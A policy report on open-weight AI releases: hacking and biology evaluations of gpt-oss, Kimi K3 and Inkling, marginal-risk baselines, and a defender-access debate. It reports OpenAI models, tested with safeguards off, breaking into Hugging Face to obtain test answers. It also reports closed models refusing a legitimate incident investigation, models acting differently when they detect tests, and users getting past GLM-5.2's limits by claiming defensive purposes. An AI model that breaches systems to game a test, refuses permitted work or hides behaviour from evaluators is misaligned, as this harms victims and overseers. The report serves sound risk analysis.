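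The study is good evidence about what an attacker could have done in 2025, since few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's. It is weaker evidence about what attackers could do later. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that they used simple agent software. The failures of gpt-oss at hacking often came from managing its time badly, mishandling its tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Better agent software might fix some of those faults without changing the weights.

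Wallace and colleagues also did not try to restore the biology knowledge that OpenAI had removed from the training text. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biological datasets. Developers sometimes cite such filtering to justify open release, according to the UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), although further training can reverse it. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the reduction. They take this as a hint that an attacker would gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing text. It also suggests that the reduction did little to make the model safer.

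### Two governments test Kimi K3

The British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 was quicker and less thorough, but it came from outside the company. Moonshot opened K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and had said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on the 27th (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Publishing findings even four days before the weights were released was an improvement on 2025, when CAISI, the American institute, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only after its release on 6 November.

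Besides the simulated attack on a corporate network, the institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. According to TechInformed, the benchmark grades progress in 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can run any program on the target. The institutes compared K3 with leading American closed models and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

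| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. K3's average of 17 steps may also overstate its ability, since the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed. The institutes estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

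UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models and K3 under different conditions. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Customers get those models with the safeguards on. They tested K3 as Moonshot hosted it, with its ineffective safeguards in place, and the assessment describes no fine-tuning of K3. The results are therefore close to an upper limit for the American models but only a lower limit for K3, which anyone would soon be able to retrain.

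Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the institutes could run, and the institutes based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. AISI had said earlier in July that it would run the wider set of tests it used on other open models only once K3's weights were public, which was too late to affect the release. It acknowledged that those tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it makes no special effort to get the models to perform at their best.

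The findings gave Moonshot four days in which it could have postponed releasing the weights, and gave everyone else some warning. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Publishing K3 anyway could have been reasonable, since four closed models on public sale had already completed the same attack in earlier tests and K3 never achieved full code execution. The assessment contained no recommendation for or against release. Its main value was in informing Moonshot's decision and warning companies with weak networks that they had little time left.

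### What tests miss

Testers often fail to get the best out of a model. Doing so is called elicitation, and it includes finding good instructions, providing suitable tools and allowing enough attempts. According to *Frontier Lag*, Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, has observed that models which fail a task without tools often succeed with a better set-up. Sometimes asking again is enough, as when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the UK institute's hacking tasks and the testers repeated the request a few times.

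A test with too few attempts can miss a dangerous ability. If a model can complete the network attack one time in ten, it has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten attempts in a row. The institutes could easily have seen K3 fail all ten of its attempts and reported that it was unable to finish. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, they would need 29 attempts.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions for a claim that a model is safe: enough trials, tests that resemble real use, and results that hold in new circumstances. It finds that existing programmes, including those of METR and the UK institute, do better on the last condition than on the other two. It also proposes that testers announce in advance which harms they will look for, how rare a failure they could detect, and what result would stop the release. That would make it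 harder for a company to choose its standard after seeing the results.

Testers also look only for dangers they have thought of. Wallace and colleagues focused on biology and hacking and admit that gpt-oss may have unintended effects in areas they did not measure. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a danger but cannot establish that a model is safe.

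Developers often have to decide whether to release a model when test results are inconclusive. Zhang reports that Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies found in 2025 that they could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons, and released their models with additional safeguards. A company that controls access to its model can respond to uncertainty with such safeguards, but one that wants to publish the weights has fewer ways to limit the risk.

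Outside testing also depends on the developer's cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the UK institute would not get access to either company's new models, and says Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues say this has become more common and could let dangerous abilities go undetected. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

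Kimi K3 sometimes shows this suspicion. *SayDo* (2026), a study of how safely models behave in conversation and when controlling robots, searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test and found them in 85 of 660 hazardous episodes (13%). The rate was 24% when the model discussed an imagined situation in chat and 5% in one of the robot-control settings, so the format of a test affects how often a model suspects that it is being tested.

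A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning may not reveal every case. It is also unclear how much this recognition affects the model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. It also cites an experiment on open-weight models in which adding or removing such remarks had little or no effect on their answers.

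An attacker can train away an open model's good behaviour, so good behaviour in a test matters less than hidden abilities. Retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, should help reveal these abilities because it rewards the model for succeeding, but some could remain hidden.

Developers can also make their tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.2 in simulations of ordinary use. On all three measures, the model's awareness of being tested was within 2.6 times the level in actual use, much closer than in traditional tests. This comparison was possible because GPT-5.2 is a closed model and its developer can see how it behaves with customers. The publisher of an open model can make the same comparison on its own hosted service, but not on private copies. A company that opens the service before publishing the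 weights, as Moonshot did with K3, could compare the model's behaviour in tests and in real use during the interval, which was eleven days for K3.

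## Marginal risk: what a release should be compared with

A worst-case test shows how much dangerous help an attacker could get from a model, but not how much of that help is already available from another model, a search engine or ordinary hacking tools. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds. It equals the expected harm over some period if the developer releases the model, minus the expected harm over the same period if the developer does not.

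Suppose criminals break into 40 hospital networks a year, and releasing a new open-weight model would raise that to 42. The total risk after release is 42 break-ins a year, and the marginal risk is 2, an increase of 5%. Marginal risk also differs from the model's capability. A model might complete a difficult attack in every test and still add almost no risk, because criminals already had a tool just as good. A weaker model might add more risk if it ran on a cheap laptop and reached people who had never had such a tool.

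AI companies mostly base their limits on a model's capabilities, which they treat as a stand-in for risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Some older industries limit the total risk directly. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and have left little data. Comparing a model with something else is easier, which is much of the appeal of marginal risk.

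### Two reports from 2024

European transport regulators already used a similar idea, requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made marginal risk central to the debate over open AI models. Borrowing from computer security, they set out six steps for analysing any kind of misuse:

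1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study could still be right, but could not show by itself that open models had increased the risk.

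They then made two preliminary analyses of their own. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made of real people without their consent, because people had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, non-experts could easily use the fine-tuned models, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models this way, hackers had long had free tools, and defenders could use the models too.

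The finding about software flaws is now out of date. It relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. In July, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models improved, so the new evidence does not refute their method. But developers have been slow to adopt it. Tse and colleagues reported in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and other models.

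The US government took up the concept in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The report counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights already public.

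NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks, prepare to act, and track how long open models took to match closed ones. In a fact sheet issued with the report, NTIA (2024) advised against restricting the weights of systems available at the time, but left open whether to restrict those of future models.

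Part of the factual basis for that advice is also out of date. NTIA wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their models would give meaningful help with biological weapons. The advice to monitor has held up better. NTIA worried that evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release, and the findings on Kimi K3 came only four days before that model's release.

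### Thinking Machines compares Inkling with public models

Thinking Machines Lab relied on marginal risk when it released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

The company first ran three sets of its own tests. One measured what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Another covered general misuse, including misuse of models that operate software tools. The third paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. In every set, the company found results similar to those of other open-weight models.

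Four outside organisations also got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that it might deceive people or sabotage their work. Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. Where safeguards were the relevant measure, the testers did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

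Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions were also comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines compared Inkling's capabilities with those of other models. It also considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use, because people could customise it and it handled images and sound. This made the comparison more useful, since a model can add risk by being easier to use, even if it is no more capable. But the company's account gives no scores and does not name the other models, so outsiders cannot tell how close the results were.

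The conclusion also depends on other companies having already published models at least as capable, and it does not show that those companies were right to do so. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and proposes widening access to future models in stages.

### Small increases add up

If developers make fifteen open releases in a row and each adds 5% to the existing risk, the 40 hospital break-ins a year become 83, because 1.05 to the 15th power is 2.08. Yet each developer can fairly say that it raised the risk only slightly. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the total risk can grow substantially even if the increase from each release looks acceptable. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep".

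Percentages also hide the fact that each increase is larger than the last. The first release adds 2 break-ins a year and the fifteenth adds almost 4, although both are increases of 5%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, and points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

An absolute limit on each release slows the growth but does not stop it. If each release could add no more than 2 break-ins a year, fifteen releases could still raise the total to 70. A ceiling on the total would stop the growth. With a ceiling of 50 break-ins a year, developers could make four releases that each added 5%, but not a fifth, which would take the total to 51.

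The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can get around any limit on how much risk one release may add by taking smaller steps. Small increases are also hard to detect. A test that can be wrong by 10% will often miss an increase of 5%, so fifteen developers in a row could honestly report finding no material increase.

The doubling holds only if every release adds risk. If fifteen companies publish equally capable models, the later ones may add little, and hospitals may repair their networks in the meantime. Total risk grows mainly when a release gives attackers a new ability or makes an old one easier to use.

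No single company can prevent most of this growth. If one of the fifteen developers holds back while the others release their models, the total falls only from 83 break-ins to 79. Marginal risk therefore measures the effect of one company's decision reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of a rule that covers all companies. A government considering a rule to stop all fifteen releases should compare 83 break-ins with 40, if it can enforce the rule.

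### Whoever publishes second has it easier

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, both better at hacking than any open model so far. The first company publishes its model's weights, which leads to 10 more break-ins a year. A month later the second company does the same, which leads to perhaps one more, because most attackers who wanted such a model already have the first. Compared with the open models available at the time, the second release looks almost harmless, though its weights are just as dangerous as the first company's.

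If a release is judged only by the risk it adds to existing models, a careless company can lower the standard for everyone else. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open release by how much risk it adds to the previous one, and warns that using existing models as the baseline could make the total risk grow exponentially. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for counting existing open-weight models in its risk assessment, because the result then depends on how much risk other companies tolerate.

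A commenter on the LessWrong post gave an extreme example. Each of several developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making it safe in time. The first such AI decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, but only because the risk was already so high with two.

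The second company may also add more risk than it thinks. According to Williams and colleagues, a second dangerous model would add nothing to misuse only if attackers knew about the first, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. They consider the last condition unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more harmful in combination.

Harm from accidents adds up across models more directly than harm from misuse. If a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice attracts new users, more people will get bad advice. The LessWrong post compares AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous viruses, and argues that one laboratory's poor security does not excuse another's. The comparison works well for accidents, because each laboratory adds its own chance of a leak, but less well for misuse, because a second hacking tool does not necessarily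 lead more people to commit crimes.

A marginal-risk comparison was enough for Inkling, but it gives the least guidance about the releases people argue about most, those of the first open model at a new level of capability. Tests can show that such a model is more capable than the others, but the developer still has to estimate how much harm will follow and whether the benefits are worth it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for any open model that is more capable than the best closed models.

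### Why defenders of open release want a comparison

Without a comparison, a government could refuse almost any release, because every general-purpose tool helps some criminals. Kapoor and colleagues note that open language models can provide accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so can an internet search. Hackers have long used Metasploit, a free program for testing network security. NTIA valued the comparison because comparing risks discourages governments from restricting open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist.

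Some defenders of open release also object to keeping open models permanently behind the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. Releasing only weaker models openly keeps the marginal risk low, but people who need the most capable model then cannot inspect it before relying on it, adapt it freely or keep their data from its developer.

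The commentary argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default. They should restrict one only if there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Under this view, governments could still require outside testing before release, with a written decision that takes the known risks into account.

In August 2025, the commentary could still describe the advantage that the best models gave bad actors as negligible, but that is hard to defend after the hacking results of 2026. Its argument about the burden of proof holds up better, because restrictions have real drawbacks and speculation is a weak reason to impose them. But confident evidence about an open model may come too late.

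### One model, three baselines

The result of a comparison depends heavily on the baseline, or what the developer compares the model with. The British and American tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability show this.

| Baseline | What attackers could use without K3 | How much K3 seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Ordinary hacking tools, with about 20 hours of an expert's time for the simulated network attack | A great deal, for attackers without that expertise |
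| Closed models | Four models on public sale that had completed the same attack in tests | Little in capability, but more if the closed models' safeguards stop real attackers |
| Open-weight models | GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 of the attack's 32 steps, against 17 for K3 | A clear increase |

Comparing an open model with closed ones helps a developer decide whether withholding the weights would protect anyone. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed release is safer, and want analysts to examine how well the safeguards on closed models work. But closed models can be withdrawn after an open release, which lowers the baseline, as happened temporarily when Anthropic's two models went offline in June 2026. A developer that had published the weights of an equally capable model because those two were on sale could not have withdrawn them.

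Existing open-weight models are the natural baseline for working out what a release changes on its first day, but this baseline can move quickly. A model that averaged 14 steps of the network attack would have been the best open-weight model on that test on 26 July 2026 but unremarkable by the 28th, because K3's weights came out on the 27th.

A baseline without modern AI shows how much total risk has risen. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers include existing AI models in the baseline, each new model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. But the Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks in a fixed baseline. It could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors accept more risk, and it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI.

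Companies have not agreed on a baseline. When the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' policies in June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. Meta asked whether a model enabled anything that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. With these different baselines, the two companies could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

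In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know enough about each other's models and safeguards to make such judgements reliably.

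A developer could compare its model with two baselines: existing open-weight models, to estimate what its own release would change, and a world without modern AI, to show how much risk has accumulated. The accumulated risk may not give one company a good reason to hold back alone, but a government could use it to decide when to consider a rule for all developers.

Developers are also tempted to include future models in the comparison. If a competitor will publish an equally capable model in March, a company that publishes in January adds only two months of extra risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this reasoning could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do the same.

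## Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more

Publishing a model's weights can also reduce harm, because the people who protect hospitals and banks get the model along with everyone else. In NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that 25 organisations signed in July, the signatories suggest that openness may be one of the most important routes to AI safety. In full, the argument runs:

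1. Defenders outnumber attackers.
2. Defenders need models as strong as the attackers'.
3. The more people look for flaws, the more they find.
4. Therefore, wide access to powerful models lowers the total harm.

The signatories say that defenders need comparable models and that many teams will find and fix flaws. Some of those teams could be criminals, so the argument depends on defenders outnumbering attackers, which the signatories do not claim. It also depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find before attackers exploit them, because a widely known flaw that nobody has repaired is more dangerous than one that nobody has noticed.

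Dario Amodei disputed the conclusion within days, in a statement that Anthropic published. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He worries that capable models could help people quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The signatories discussed cybersecurity and did not mention biology, so both sides could be right if broad access favors defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology.

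### More defenders than attackers

Far more people protect computer networks than attack them, and a single repair can protect many networks. A fix to a popular web server, for example, protects everyone who installs it. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, similarly argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, replies in the same article that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

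Suppose a region has 200 clinics and one gang. If 190 clinics install an update promptly, the gang can still attack the other ten, even though it is outnumbered. AI also reduces the number of people needed for an attack. In the Hugging Face break-in, a single system of AI agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

In biology, doctors and virologists outnumber would-be attackers by even more, but their numbers help less. One attacker may be enough, because a virus spreads by itself. A vaccine also has to reach each person separately, while a software company can send the same update to millions of computers at almost no cost.

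### Finding flaws and repairing them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has produced the best evidence on whether finding more flaws makes software safer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it considered too dangerous for general release, so that they could search important software for flaws. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that checking flaws, reporting them and writing the repairs now held back progress, rather than finding them.

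Openwall (2026), a security project, quotes Anthropic's figures for open-source software: the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of only 97 repairs (6%). For the most serious flaws, it knew of 75 repairs out of 530 (14%). Some maintainers, the people who look after these projects, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design repairs, according to an account of the company's update on longform.social. The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low numbers and complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic withheld the details, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge why they are so low.

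If thousands more people had used an equally strong open model in the same weeks, they would have sent more reports to the same overworked maintainers. Wide access would help more if maintainers used the models to write and test fixes, though someone would still have to check the results.

Attackers can also learn from repairs. Open-source projects often publish a repair before their users receive the update, and the repair reveals where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, security repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One of these attacks would give an attacker access to files on the computer of anyone they could get to visit a certain web page.

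The signatories also mean that many researchers can examine an open model itself, and they compare this to open-source software. But a programmer can read source code and correct the faulty line. Nobody can yet read billions of weights that way, so outside researchers have to look for a model's faults by experiment.

More searching for weaknesses is riskier in biology than in software, because a weakness in people can't be fixed with a software update. If a virologist discovers that a certain mutation helps a virus evade immunity, publishing the discovery could help vaccine makers prepare, but it could also help an attacker choose what to build.

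### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest known case of defenders who needed an AI model and could not use a closed one. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software, then stole passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models, detected the activity. To work out what had happened, staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

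The staff had first tried leading closed models. Their requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later post in which Hugging Face named the models as Claude Opus and Fable and said they refused much of the work. Hugging Face then switched to a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to run faster.

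Five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its closed models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them.

*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an open letter to readers of the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, presents this as a reversal of the usual story: a closed model attacked, other closed models failed to help the defenders, and an open one did help. The case shows that safeguards can stop a legitimate investigator in an emergency, and that an open model can solve the problem. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to choose and check, before an attack, a model they can run themselves. It added that the incident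 was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Anyone arguing that open release lowers harm overall would also have to count the attackers GLM-5.2 helps. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers' forums where people shared ways around the model's limits. Some found that they only had to tell the model they wanted to protect their own company. The break-in also does not show that safeguards on closed models fail against customers, because OpenAI had deliberately switched its safeguards off.

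The case also weakens the claim that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. GLM-5.2 was much less capable than the intruder. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. It was still more useful than stronger models that refused to do the work. Analysing a finished attack is probably easier than carrying one out, but other defensive work needs more ability. A company that searches its own software for flaws, for example, wants to find everything that the best attacker would find. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), one security researcher says he uses the strongest models to see how attack skills are developing. He fears that restricting those models would leave defenders less able to anticipate new attacks.

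Vaccine researchers have a similar need, since safeguards may block their questions about dangerous viruses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, all of which had both peaceful and harmful uses. That would suit both vaccine researchers and attackers. Few institutions are equipped to work with dangerous viruses, so a developer could approve them one by one much more easily than it could approve every organisation with a computer network.

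### Access for approved defenders

OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved defenders access to its most capable hacking models. It admitted Hugging Face only after the break-in. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have avoided the refusals from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's approval would not have changed how Claude responded.

Even with trusted access to a closed model, Hugging Face would have had to send another company the logs, which contained attack code and references to stolen credentials. That company might have been OpenAI, whose models had carried out the intrusion, though nobody at Hugging Face knew this at the time. A developer could avoid the problem by installing a closed model on an approved customer's own machines, but each installation would give thieves another place to steal the weights.

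Approved defenders also depend on continued permission from the developer and the government. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for defenders along with everyone else. Safeguards can become stricter from one model to the next. A security specialist told SC Media that he still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis.

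Project Glasswing gives defenders a period when they have the strongest model and most attackers do not, which open release cannot do. In June, Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). The programme's roughly 200 members are a tiny share of the organisations that need protection, but they can still help a great many people if they make widely used software. A hospital outside the programme benefits when a member repairs the operating system the hospital uses. However, the programme does not protect the hospital's custom software or help its staff during an attack.

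Z.ai offers maintainers help without restricting the model. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Maintainers left out of Glasswing can therefore get help, but attackers get the same model on the same day.

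### How far open models lag behind

The head start that closed release gives defenders lasts until an open model catches up. The UK's AISI measured this lag in hacking ability in July 2026, using two kinds of test. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the most likely leaders among open-weight models, with earlier closed models.

One test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, 25 needed one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task.

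The other test was the 32-step network attack that AISI later used to evaluate Kimi K3. The simulated network has about 20 machines. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
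| Closest closed model on the network attack | Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost per short task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
| Cost of a full-length attempt at the network attack | $46, against about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |

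AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also much cheaper. One attempt with Opus cost as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although repeated attempts help an attacker only if the model sometimes succeeds.

AISI puts less weight on the network result because it ran far fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, leans towards the second explanation, saying that open models can look strong on narrow tests but handle unfamiliar work less well. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly finds that the best closed models are ahead mainly in reliability over long operations.

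The simulated network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI based its costs on advertised prices and says actual costs may differ. It also says that the study covers only hacking, and that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

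Later measurements suggest they are doing so. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different index and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched a closed model from June on three harder simulated networks. The lag was about four and a half months, or about five going by the date the weights were published in November.

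*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two, on a small network with antivirus software on every machine. When the models had to start from outside a better-protected version of the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. With so few attempts, one model could be somewhat better than the other. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and a successful attack cost about $42. Moonshot had cut hacking data from the model's training, so either the cut made little difference or K3.1 Pro would have been stronger without it.

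### Enough time to prepare?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months is plenty of time to repair one flaw but may be too little to repair thousands. On 22 May, about six weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic knew of repairs for only 6% of the open-source flaws it had reported. It planned to report another 827 serious flaws, according to longform.social. Maintainers could repair many more in four to seven months, but users would still need time to install each repair.

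Defenders can become safer without repairing every flaw. A hospital can use the months to update its machines, limit what each account can do and keep backups that an attacker cannot reach. These measures still work against the best open model. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two closed OpenAI models succeeded in every completed attempt with their safeguards off. AISI thinks open models will probably match today's best closed models during 2027.

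A lag of a few months is much less useful against a new virus. The US regulator authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and producing and distributing billions of doses took much longer. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up the vaccines, as a best case that still took years. AISI's figure does not apply to biology, but SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in that field too.

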